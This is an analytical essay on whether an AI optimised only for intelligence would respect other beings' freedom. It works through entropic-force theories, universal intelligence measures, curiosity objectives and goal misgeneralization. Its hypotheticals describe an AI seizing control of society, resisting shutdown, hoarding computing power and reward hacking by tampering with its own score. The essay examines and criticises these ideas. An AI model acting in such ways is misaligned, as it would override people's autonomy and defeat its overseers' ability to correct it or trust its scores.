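# Whether an AI built only to be intelligent would respect the freedom of other beings

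## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial superintelligence usually means a hypothetical machine that would far exceed human performance in nearly every field of thought. Much of the writing about it concerns the danger that such a machine might treat people as obstacles or raw material. Other writers think a machine whose only aim was intelligence would leave other beings free, or at least unharmed, because harming them would be stupid.

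Some people hold this view. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes over AI risk, breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. Four of the speakers argue roughly that a mind clever enough to destroy the world would also be clever enough to think about ethics, so stories about a single-minded destroyer make little sense. Five speakers make a related argument, that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection and machines did not evolve. A newspaper column made a version of the case in October 2026.

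The inference conflates being intelligent, wanting something, doing no harm, and letting others decide for themselves. An AI can have some of these without the others, as two of the claim's own defenders show.

### Two statements of the claim

The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross states the claim briefly in *Engines Of Freedom*, an essay for the website Edge. He starts from a theory in a companion piece, *Intelligence As a Property*, where he proposes that intelligence is a process that tries to maximise future freedom of action, rather than a fixed trait. His evidence is causal entropic forcing, a simple physical rule that reproduced behaviour such as tool use and social cooperation in models. In his example, a robot holding a tool can reach more futures than a robot without one, so an intelligent robot will use the tool.

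He writes that such machines "should have great empathy for humans", because understanding people's feelings helps a machine reach goals that need their collaboration. He says destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent", because it is hard to undo and so closes off options.

The freedom in this theory is the machine's own. Wissner-Gross adds that, for safety, designers should consider machines that maximise humanity's future freedom of action instead. This is a considerable concession, because the change would be unnecessary if seeking its own freedom made a machine safe.

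He offers algorithmic trading as a preview of life with such machines. He suggests that wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom, and that markets tend to move it from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. So in his own example, the machine gains options by reducing someone else's. In response, he proposes controlling AIs from outside, with licences, circuit breakers that could cut them off from the world, and even "intelligence taxes".

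Prashant Bhushan, an Indian Supreme Court lawyer who studied philosophy of science, reaches a similar premise without relying on physics. Writing for The Wire, an Indian news site, he describes a superintelligence as "pure intelligence", free of greed, hate and the other emotions that drive people. He holds that one sign of true intelligence is recognising that you do not achieve a goal by harming anyone unnecessarily, and that cooperation works better.

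Bhushan argues that a pure intelligence would want to solve problems, and that the largest are an unstable planet and an unstable human society. To stabilise society, it would take away people's weapons. It would then need a society whose members' desires do not conflict, and since 3,000 years of religion and philosophy have failed to produce one, the machine would have to take control. It would lay down rules, design the schools, and reshape human psychology to make people less selfish. It would eliminate humans "if, and only if" it saw no other way to end the instability they cause. Bhushan also argues that attempts to switch it off would fail.

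The argument depends on the word "unnecessarily". A burglar who prefers empty houses avoids unnecessary harm but still steals. The premise rules out cruelty and waste, but it lets the machine decide what its project requires.

Bhushan's superintelligence might still be benevolent, in the sense of wanting people to do well, but it does not respect their autonomy. Respecting a being's autonomy means leaving its choices to it even when overriding them would serve one's own goals and go unpunished. The machine in his later article, *can a digital superintelligence be a force for good*, is even further from this. It needs a stable society to pursue its main goal, understanding the universe, and therefore "would privilege" compassionate people over domineering ones, so the consideration people receive depends on how well their characters suit its research.

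Some readers would give up their autonomy to a kind ruler, given what war and climate change may otherwise bring. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can compensate for that loss, because it would leave people under someone else's control, much as slaves are. This is a strong claim, and many philosophers value autonomy less highly. But however much autonomy matters, ruling people kindly is different from respecting their freedom, so an argument that an AI would be a kind ruler does not show that it would respect people's freedom.

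### Capability, goals and freedom

From here on, intelligence means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situation. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom describes it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A route planner has a narrow version of this skill and finds the fastest route equally well for an ambulance or a getaway car.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains can confuse it with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel recalls offering this definition and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and he argues that real power comes mostly from authority and from the trust of people willing to collaborate.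 Capability should therefore mean skill alone, not the money, office or army an agent commands. The distinction matters to whether an AI would respect the freedom of others, because whether they can retaliate depends on power, and a very intelligent AI may have little power or a great deal.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. In Bhushan's example, a man wants money for some comfort it would buy, and if we keep asking why he wants each thing, we eventually reach something he wants for its own sake. Bhushan thinks such chains end in emotion for humans and would end in solving problems for a machine.

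A situation is a problem only for someone who would prefer a different one. War is a problem for people who want peace, but not for an arms dealer who profits from it. If a machine sets out to solve the problem of social instability, it already has the goal of stability, or some other goal that stability serves. Bhushan has therefore given his pure intelligence a final goal, and most of what he predicts follows from that goal, not from the intelligence. Other final goals are at least conceivable. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

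The objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase, such as points in a video game or the share of answers graders mark correct.

Freedom also has more than one meaning. In *Agency-Freedom and Option-Freedom* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that rival theories of social freedom often differ because they address different topics under one name. Some concern a person's options, and others concern the person as an agent. Here, option freedom means how many different futures a being can bring about by its own actions. A villager with a road, a ferry and a railway station has more of it than a villager with one road.

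Even counting options is difficult, since three parallel roads to the same town might be three options or one. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Michael Garnett defends keeping the number of options in the measure of freedom, against critics who think that only variety matters and others who think nobody can divide liberties into countable units without first deciding what is worth doing.

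Autonomy is a being's standing and ability to run its life by its own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, substantially revised 2025) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are a person's own and not the product of manipulation. A smoker who cannot quit may have every option open to her and still lack control over this one habit. Someone who joins a strict religious order gives up most of her options by her own judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether she remains autonomous afterwards.

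The difference matters for Bhushan's ruler, because a machine that reshaped what people want could take away their autonomy while leaving them every option they had and even adding some.

### What engineers train and what they get

An AI "built only to be intelligent" is an AI whose only training objective is intelligence. Given how engineers make current systems, we cannot assume that it would pursue only intelligence. They begin with a network containing a very large set of adjustable numbers. They repeatedly let it act, score the result against the objective, and shift the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The pursued goal, meaning what the trained system in fact steers towards, is whatever tendency this process leaves behind. The score constrains that tendency only in situations that came up during training.

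The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, even though nothing was wrong with the objective. In another case in the report, the score itself was a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted. People's feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects examples like the coin experiment from several domains and stresses that a system can competently pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one.

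An agent can fail in an unfamiliar setting because it pursues the wrong goal, even though it still has the skill it learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching cheese, and every training method they tried produced a mouse that did well when the cheese was in the corner. They then scored the trained mice on whether they reached the corner, which had not been scored in training. Mice that failed to fetch cheese from elsewhere could still reach the corner. Where a training method kept performance high on the cheese itself, the researchers count the error as prevented, so it is not inevitable.

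*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the matter formally. Call the training objective U and some other goal U′. Let S be the set of conditions that occur in training, and M_σ the environment under a particular condition σ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Opt picks out the best policies for a given goal. Training is ambiguous between U and U′ if

Opt(U, M_σ) = Opt(U′, M_σ) for every σ in S.

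When the coin is always in one place, "get the coin" and "get to that place" satisfy the equation, so no score from those conditions could favour an agent that pursues the coin over one that pursues the place. Outside S the equality may fail. An agent misgeneralises there if it remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. The paper's lemma shows only that ambiguous training can produce such an agent, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

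Suppose a company trains a system only to score highly on a measure of intelligence. A taste for hard puzzles, an eagerness to please the examiners, or an interest in controlling the computer that records the scores might each go with high scores throughout training. The system could also come out considerate, even though consideration was not part of the objective. The goal a system pursues therefore can't be inferred from its training objective, but arguments about what "an intelligence maximiser" would want usually depend on that inference.

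### Three routes to respect, and a test

Writers who expect respect from intelligence get there by three routes, often using more than one at a time.

One argument for the claim is that a sufficiently good reasoner would discover that it owes respect to others and would act on that discovery. The classic version comes from Immanuel Kant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the key step, I must value my own capacity to govern myself by reasons, and that capacity depends on nothing peculiar to me, so I owe the same respect to everyone else who has it. Hooker and Kim applied the idea to machines in 2019, arguing that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical.

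*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) objects that human beings are autonomous and often choose badly. A Kantian can reply that people who choose badly have to that extent failed to govern themselves. But this makes the standard for being "truly autonomous" so demanding that a machine could be enormously capable without meeting it.

Another argument is that an intelligent agent would respect others' freedom, even without a duty to, because doing so serves whatever it already wants. Wissner-Gross's point about collaboration is an argument of this kind, as is Bhushan's remark that cooperation is the most effective way to reach a goal. In his October 2026 column *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Majid Rafizadeh suggests that a far greater intelligence might find domination "inefficient or self-defeating", though he acknowledges that nobody has observed intelligence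 at that scale. Whether domination is inefficient or self-defeating must depend on circumstances, mainly on what the other party can offer or withhold.

The remaining argument is that intelligence, properly understood, already includes respect. Rafizadeh also relies on this argument. He thinks the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest, and he grants that his definition of intelligence is not the traditional one. If nothing counts as intelligent unless it is kind, then intelligent machines will be kind by definition. But if engineers build a machine that plans, persuades and writes software better than any person and is not kind, refusing to call it intelligent will not make it less dangerous to anyone in its way. Wissner-Gross's definition is more substantial, since it describes a process that one could look for in a machine. Yet it mentions only the machine's own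 options, and other people's freedom enters his argument later, as something the machine benefits from respecting.

Comparing the routes requires a case in which respect would be visible and nothing else could be mistaken for it. The test is whether the agent still respects another being's freedom when doing so leaves the agent worse off and the other being cannot retaliate.

Both conditions are necessary. If respecting others doesn't interfere with an agent's goals, an indifferent agent passes as easily as a respectful one. The sand-counting machine, for example, leaves people alone until it needs the beach they are sitting on. A merely prudent agent also passes if the other being can retaliate. Bhushan's superintelligence fails by his own description, because it overrides people as soon as their choices threaten stability, and he insists that they could not stop it. Wissner-Gross's argument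 from collaboration doesn't apply once a machine can manage without collaborators. His essay also argues from the irreversibility of destruction and from the possible existence of still higher intelligences. These arguments are more interesting under the test because neither requires the victim to be able to retaliate.

A stronger party could pass this test and still leave the weaker one unfree, on the account Pettit gives in *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*. His example is Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law of her time lets her husband Thorvald decide where she goes, whom she sees and which church she attends. He dotes on her and lets her do as she likes. Pettit holds that she is unfree because she can choose as she wishes only while he is willing to let her. Suppose that Thorvald would never interfere, whatever he stood to lose by holding back. He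 would pass the test, but Nora's only protection would still be his character. The test concerns only the stronger party's disposition, and Pettit holds that the weaker party's freedom also requires a law that the stronger one cannot set aside at will.

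## What an objective of intelligence says when written down

An engineer who wants a machine to pursue intelligence has to give it a quantity that a computer can calculate. Researchers have proposed several, some for comparing machines and others as objectives for a machine to pursue. If intelligence alone led a machine to respect the freedom of other beings, taking that freedom away should lower these quantities.

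### Measures of skill

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take the idea of intelligence as skill at reaching goals in many kinds of situation and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The agent π is a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ sets the probabilities of what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ.

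K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves it. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048. The weighted rewards add up to Υ, the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments carry the most weight, so an agent that misses easy patterns can't make up for it by excelling at one speciality. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the table is of some use in almost every environment and Deep Blue only plays chess.

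The goal is part of the environment μ. The agent always tries to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter compare this with training a dog, which works for treats while the trainer decides which trick earns them. They chose this arrangement because building one goal into the agent would have tied it to that goal.

Suppose an environment contains a person in a locked room and an agent with the key. In one version, the agent earns reward for each day the door is open, and in a second, for each day it stays shut. The two descriptions differ only in the line that assigns the reward, so they are about equally long and carry about the same weight. An agent with a high Υ works out which version it is in and acts accordingly. An agent that always let the person out would score lower because it would earn nothing in the second version.

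The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every environment in E as possible, giving simpler ones more credence, and then shifts credence towards those that fit its observations. It considers every way the future might go and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes AIXI as a combination of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning from data, with the standard theory of rational choice. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. But if one could, AIXI would be superb at running either a hospital or a labour camp, depending on whether it was rewarded for recovered patients or tonnes of coal.

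Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". They add that when two agents' goals conflict, the one with much more of this kind of intelligence will typically win, though a more skilled agent can still lose if it has less power. If they are even roughly right, a high score makes an agent's goals matter more to everyone else without making those goals better.

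Two definitions from 2026 start from physics instead of rewards. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the power to bring about futures that would otherwise be very unlikely. Wissner-Gross's theory is about how many futures stay open, whereas this one is about how far a system can steer towards rare ones. The measure is

I = (P(V) − δ) / δ

where V is a set of rare but valid futures, δ is the probability of V if the system has no influence, and P(V) is the probability of V once the system acts. If an outcome had a 1 in 1,000 chance and a system turns that into an even chance, I is 499.

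Noise also produces unlikely events, so Chattopadhyay counts only valid futures. Validity depends on the domain. In physics it may mean that the future is physically possible, and in language that the sentence makes sense. Somebody therefore has to choose the criterion. If they counted a future as valid only when people remain free in it, a system could score highly only by bringing about such futures, but the respect for freedom would come from whoever wrote the criterion. Without that requirement, a future in which malaria is gone and a future in which one firm owns every power station may count equally if both were equally unlikely.

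Other agents appear in this theory because a system can't steer well without predicting them. Chattopadhyay proves that, under certain assumptions, a system with a poor internal picture of the rare futures available to it can't score highly, however strong its means of acting. So the system models what others will perceive, infer and do, just as a poker player does to win her opponents' money.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, measures the useful physical work a system does for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. The theory uses an operator to pick out the work relevant to a goal, and the user of the theory has to supply that goal. It treats everything outside the agent's boundary, including people, as part of the environment. Fagan also outlines an approach to AI safety based on limits on entropy production and information flow, but a machine could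 presumably stay within those limits and still imprison people.

### A score that rises with computing power

A measure of intelligence becomes an objective when engineers reward a machine for scoring well on it. They might reward it for solving more problems, or for improving itself so that it can solve more later. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, describes work going back to 1987 on systems that inspect their own learning method, improve it, and then improve the way they improve it. He sees no limits to this except computability and physics. Some thinkers, including the philosopher Nick Land, have gone further and treated the growth of intelligence as an end in itself.

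Schmidhuber holds that AIs need the freedom to set their own goals, because without it they won't become as smart as AIs that have it. He expects such machines to go where most of the physical resources are, so they can build more and bigger AIs. The freedom he describes is for the machines. An objective of self-improvement includes nothing about the freedom of other beings, but improvement requires hardware and electricity, which those beings also use.

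A hypothetical machine illustrates the difficulty. Its score is log2(1 + c), where c is the number of units of computing power it holds, and only 100 units exist. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so once the machine has a lot of computing power, it must roughly double its holdings to gain one more point. If it takes everything, it scores log2(101), or about 6.66. If it leaves 10 units to others, it scores log2(91), or about 6.51, and nothing in the objective makes up for the 0.15 points it loses.

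For other beings that have nothing, receiving 10 units might be worth log2(11), or 3.46 points, on the same scale, about 23 times what the machine loses by giving them up. A person dividing the units fairly would hand some over, but the machine has no reason to, because only its own holdings count towards its score.

Even a very intelligent machine with this objective would have no reason to dismiss a loss of 0.15 points as petty, because the objective includes nothing else to weigh the loss against. More intelligence would help it find units it had missed.

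Two changes to the example do alter the result. If taking the last 10 units meant a fight that would destroy more than 10, the machine would score higher by leaving them. If the score stopped rising at 90 units, the machine would have no reason to take the rest, but the others would be safe only until those units got in its way, because it would have no reason to leave them alone either.

All this concerns a machine that really pursues its score, which, as the coin experiment showed, training does not guarantee.

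### What the score leaves out

The obvious fix is to reward the machine for leaving something to others. Suppose its designers add a bonus of 0.20 points to its score whenever other beings have at least 10 units. The machine then scores 6.71 by leaving them 10 units and 6.66 by taking everything, so it leaves them 10. It won't leave an eleventh, because that would lower its score by 0.016 points without increasing the bonus.

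The bonus also counts the computing power people hold, whether or not they can use it. The machine could register 10 units in people's names, lock the building and still collect its 0.20 points. The designers wanted people to be able to use the computing power as they saw fit, but they specified only ownership. Each clause they added would cover only a case someone had thought of. If they required access, for example, the machine could grant it and read everything people did with it.

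Value specification is the task of writing an objective that includes everything a system's designers want it to give weight to. Everitt and colleagues list it among the main problems for general AI. They report that Bostrom thinks it much harder than it looks, that Davis criticized his argument in 2015, and that Bensinger defended it the same year. People can reasonably disagree about how hard the task is, but someone has to do it, because a system that pursues its objective gives weight only to what is in the objective or affects something in it.

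An alternative to writing clauses by hand is to teach the AI. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Jürgen Schmidhuber says that AIs can in principle learn ethics from demonstrations, much as children do. Parents let children explore, but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. He adds that nobody can prove that the pupils will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents. Teaching may well be a better method than a list of bonuses. But it counts against the idea that intelligence is enough, because the child with the lens is already curious and quite clever, and the concern for the ants comes from the parents.

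Designers can also fail to get the intelligence they asked for. The invented score is meant to measure intelligence, but it counts computing power, and idle processors count as much as busy ones. The machine could own all 100 units and score 6.66 without ever solving a problem. If it controlled the computer that keeps the count, it could type in a bigger number without acquiring any processors.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Everitt and colleagues treat reward gaming and corruption of the reward signal as parts of the specification problem.

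A better test of intelligence would reduce the problem but not remove it. Nobody can compute Υ, so a practical test has to sample a limited number of environments. Legg and Hutter note a similar difficulty with randomness. For any fixed set of randomness tests, someone could construct a sequence that follows a pattern and still passes them all. Similarly, a system could memorise good responses to the sampled environments and fail in others. A large, secret and changing sample would make that harder, and past some point actually being able to solve problems may be the easiest way to score well.

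Legg and Hutter describe an environment that is complex in every other way but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so all agents do equally well in it, however intelligent they are. A machine that tampered with its own reward signal and took control of it would have turned its surroundings into such an environment. An intelligence objective may therefore not reliably produce intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will also produce consideration for others.

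### Curiosity

Computing power is a crude thing to reward. Many researchers would prefer an objective that sends a machine out to learn about the world, and Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on one since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets it out in four steps. The agent stores everything it has observed. It keeps looking for patterns that let it describe those observations in fewer bits. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved. And it chooses its actions so as to earn as much of this reward as it can:

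reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

His example of a large saving is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that covers many observations of falling apples and other objects. A smaller example would be an agent whose raw tide readings take up 10,000 bits. When it notices that the tides follow the moon, it can store the same readings in 2,000 bits, and its reward is the 8,000 bits saved. The next month's tides follow the same rule, so it gets almost no reward from them.

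Reward therefore depends on progress. A dark room is boring because the agent can already predict it perfectly, and a screen of random flicker is boring because no amount of study will make it predictable. Between these extremes, data becomes what Schmidhuber calls "temporarily interesting" while the observer is still learning to compress it. The agent also drops a subject when progress on it takes more effort than progress elsewhere. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) takes up the idea again.

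Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity into machines mainly because understanding the world usually helps them with their other tasks, especially when other rewards are rare. He notes that this reasoning ignores the chance that curiosity might "kill the cat", meaning that it might harm the curious machine itself. A machine's curiosity could also harm the people it studies.

This objective gives other beings a larger place than the computing score does, because they are sources of observations. A machine rewarded for finding new patterns has some reason to keep complicated things around, and human beings are among the most complicated things we know of.

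### Keeping humans because they are interesting

Schmidhuber has long argued that curiosity would make advanced AI fairly safe for humans to be around. He told The Hindu that superintelligent machines won't really rule people but "will be very interested in us". In his 2024 talk, he predicted that AI scientists would be fascinated by how they emerged from human civilisation. Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), a podcast description, reports him as arguing that this fascination would lead them to protect life.

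Elon Musk has made a similar case for truth-seeking. The encyclopedia article *Grok (chatbot)* records that in April 2023 he announced plans for "a maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe. When he launched his company xAI, he called this his best idea for AI safety. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, he expected such an AI to favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

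Musk compares having humanity with having none, but a machine would have many more choices. It could keep eight billion people or eight thousand, and it could keep them in their own cities or in an enclosure with cameras. People keep animals they find interesting in zoos. Similarly, a machine's interest in people might give it a reason to keep some of them, but not necessarily to keep all of them or leave them free.

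The machine also might not need anyone alive. An agent that stores everything could go on compressing its records of people after they were gone. Much of Schmidhuber's argument concerns the machines' interest in their own origins, but they could study that history without living people, just as palaeontologists study dinosaurs from fossils.

A defender can reply that free people are more interesting than captives. Biologists often learn things from chimpanzees in a forest that they would never learn from caged ones, and a free civilisation keeps producing new music and science. This is a good reply, and probably true for some subjects. It gives the machine a reason to leave people free as long as their freedom yields more new patterns than interference would.

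Experiments exist because watching is often not enough. The agent in Schmidhuber's framework earns reward for creating new patterns as well as for finding them. If a village had lived by the same customs for 300 years, such an agent might have little left to learn from watching it, and could learn more by cutting off the water to see what the villagers did. Villagers who drew their curtains would also deprive it of data. Respecting people's autonomy includes allowing them privacy and letting them live in ways that offer an observer nothing new.

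Being truthful wouldn't make such a machine respect freedom, because it could know that its captives hated captivity and still keep them captive. Protecting life wouldn't be enough either. Wardens protect rhinos by fencing them in, tranquillising them and sawing off their horns, all without their consent.

An AI's interest in people may not last, as Schmidhuber accepts. He told The Hindu that machines would be very interested in people only "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation". In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected them to lose interest once they understood life, as anybody does with things they have understood. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in one another, and not so much in frogs, humans and ants. Human culture may change fast enough to stay interesting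 for a very long time. But the agent also weighs the effort each subject takes to study, so people would have to stay more rewarding to study than the other AIs.

Musk has sounded less sure lately. Fortune (2025) reports that at the launch of the chatbot Grok 4, he said he found it somewhat unnerving to have an intelligence far superior to our own, and asked whether it would be bad or good for humanity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reads Musk as not very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If that reading is fair, Musk no longer puts much weight on humans being interesting.

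Schmidhuber's other argument doesn't depend on the machines being interested in anybody. He told The Hindu that space has a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, so the machines will emigrate and have little to do with people. He says that we are much smarter than frogs, and there are still lots of frogs. He thinks the beings to fear are those who share your goals and have to fight you for them.

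The invented machine shows why this argument has some merit. If a billion units existed instead of 100, leaving 10 of them to others would lower its score by about one seventy-millionth of a point. Almost any trouble in taking them would outweigh the gain. But the machines would start out on Earth, and they would want electricity and land before they had any means of leaving. People want those things too, so by Schmidhuber's own rule the two sides would have something to fight over. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expects AIs with many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans. He adds that the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good.

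He also concedes to The Hindu that humans have wiped out many species by accident, including some they never knew existed. People did this mostly by clearing the places where the animals lived.

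## Machines that keep their own options open

The machine in Wissner-Gross's essay tries to keep as many futures open to itself as it can, rather than to gain computing power or satisfy curiosity. This theory is the best technical support for the claim that intelligence leads to respect. It includes equations, as well as simulations in which simple agents cooperate without being told to. In one version of the mathematics, an agent can even gain by setting another body free.

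### A force towards more futures

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) builds on a kind of force that physicists already use. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more tangled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to tangle them again. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system can take and how evenly probability is spread over them. The pull equals the temperature times the entropy gradient, which is how steeply entropy rises in the direction where it rises fastest.

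Wissner-Gross and Freer count futures instead of arrangements. They take a system in its present state and consider every path it might follow over a fixed period τ, each with its own probability. The causal path entropy is

Sc = −kB × Σ Pr(path) × ln Pr(path), summed over every possible path,

where kB is a constant that converts the result into physical units. (The paper uses an integral instead of a sum, because paths vary continuously.) If a system has only one possible path, Sc is zero. With four equally likely paths it is kB × ln 4, or 1.39 kB. If one of the four has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it falls to about 0.17 kB, because the system nearly always does the same thing.

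The force follows the pattern of the rubber band:

F = Tc × gradient of Sc.

The force pushes the system in the direction where Sc is larger. Calculating Sc after a slight move in each direction shows which way that is. Tc, the causal path temperature, sets the force's strength, and τ sets how far ahead the calculation runs. The force disappears if τ is zero, if the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, or if the world looks the same from every position, because then no move leads to more futures than any other.

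The science writer Philip Ball (2013) explains that real gas molecules go wherever the prevailing forces take them, while a particle under the new rule in effect plans ahead. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could estimate the force by simulating many random futures with a learned model of its world.

They tried the force on four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. From the upright position the cart can send the pole to any other angle with little energy, so balancing keeps more motions available.

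The other two systems copied tests that scientists give to animals such as chimpanzees and crows. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stood for the animal. One small disc lay inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lay outside. Under the force, the large disc knocked the outer disc into the tube, where it dislodged the inner disc and brought it within reach.

In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a handle. A string joined the handles and ran around a bar that held an object out of reach. Pulling together moved the object far better than pulling alone or out of step, and the discs started from uneven positions, so they had to time their efforts. Each disc followed its own force, and the two lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the object within reach of both.

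Remarkably, the two discs cooperated without any rule telling them to. But Wissner-Gross and Freer designed the puzzle so that neither disc could do well alone, and the separate compartments presumably kept either from shoving the other aside. The result suggests that option-seeking agents may work together when each needs the other. An agent shows respect when it holds back even though it loses by doing so and has nothing to fear from the other. The paper is less comforting about that case, since it suggests that such agents might be "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources.

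### Whose motion counts

The way Wissner-Gross and Freer measure the diversity of paths supports the claim more than the cooperation puzzle does. They measure it over all of a system's degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its parts can move, though the force acts on only some of these. When the large disc dislodged the one in the tube, the total diversity could rise because the freed disc had many more paths open to it.

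Suppose a machine driven by this force guards a prisoner. She can only sit, stand or pace in her locked cell, but an hour after it is opened she could be on any street in the city. Her possible movements count toward the total the machine is driven to increase, so opening the cell may well raise that total. If it does, the machine has a reason to let her out, even if she will never help it and could never harm it. Computing power or curiosity alone would give a machine less reason to free her.

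However, another being's motion can count even when she does not cause it. In the simulations, the random jostling acted only on the parts that were subject to the force. The freed disc stayed put until something hit it, so freeing it added to the total mainly by giving the large disc more ways to knock it about.

Random motion is a poor measure of freedom, even when the thing moving is a person. Option freedom depends on a being's own actions, whereas path entropy ignores who or what causes a future. A woman who takes the same bus to visit her mother every Sunday could go anywhere, but she has made up her mind, so her path is predictable and adds little to the total entropy. If a machine scrambled the bus routes and she ended up in a random suburb each week, her paths would become more varied and the total would rise, although she could no longer visit her mother. The machine might raise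 the total even more by making objects move randomly, for example by emptying a sack of ping-pong balls down a staircase.

A related theory also depends on what the designers choose to count. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022) that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. On this view, agents seek rewards such as food only because these let them keep moving. Their simulated agents dance, play hide-and-seek and show "a basic form of altruistic behavior". *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the reward, which gives separate weights to variety in the agent's actions and variety in the states it passes through. The agent may have a reason to let another creature roam if designers include that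 creature's position in the state, but this reason weakens or disappears if they leave it out or give variety of states a low weight.

### Objections to the theory

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the force should be zero in all of Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples. His proof treats time as a series of short steps. At each step the system moves in a way that its current state determines, and then receives a random kick. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of what the steps contribute:

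S(x0) = s0 + s1 + … + s(T−1),

where x0 is the starting state and T is the number of steps. The kicks follow a bell curve, so each s depends only on how widely the kicks vary. If they vary equally widely everywhere, which is what Kappen means by state-independent noise, then each step adds the same amount wherever the system happens to be. The total is therefore the same from every starting state. A quantity that is the same everywhere has no gradient, so F is zero.

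For example, a walker might toss a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. Three tosses give eight equally likely sequences, whether she starts in the middle of a field or near its edge. Kappen argues that the walls in these simulations don't change this, because objects bounce off them and a bounced path is only the mirror image of the path that the wall prevented. Walls that absorbed anyone who reached them would change it.

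Kappen acknowledges that his proof has limits. If the calculation leaves out some of the moving parts, the simple sum no longer holds, and he grants that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the box or the pole. If time is continuous instead of divided into steps, the path entropy becomes infinite. Comparing the system's motion with some reference motion can fix this, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. In a separate reply, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) accepts only part of their claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths.

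Kappen denies that the published formula explains why the discs cooperated, though he does not dispute that they did. This makes it risky to use the formula to predict how a superintelligence would treat people.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernie Davis criticised the work more broadly in The New Yorker. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, reports that they thought the physics was made up, since real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball defends the paper on this point because physicists often ask what would happen if an invented law held. He quotes Davis as replying that physicists may like a single short equation that produces roughly intelligent behaviour, but psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones.

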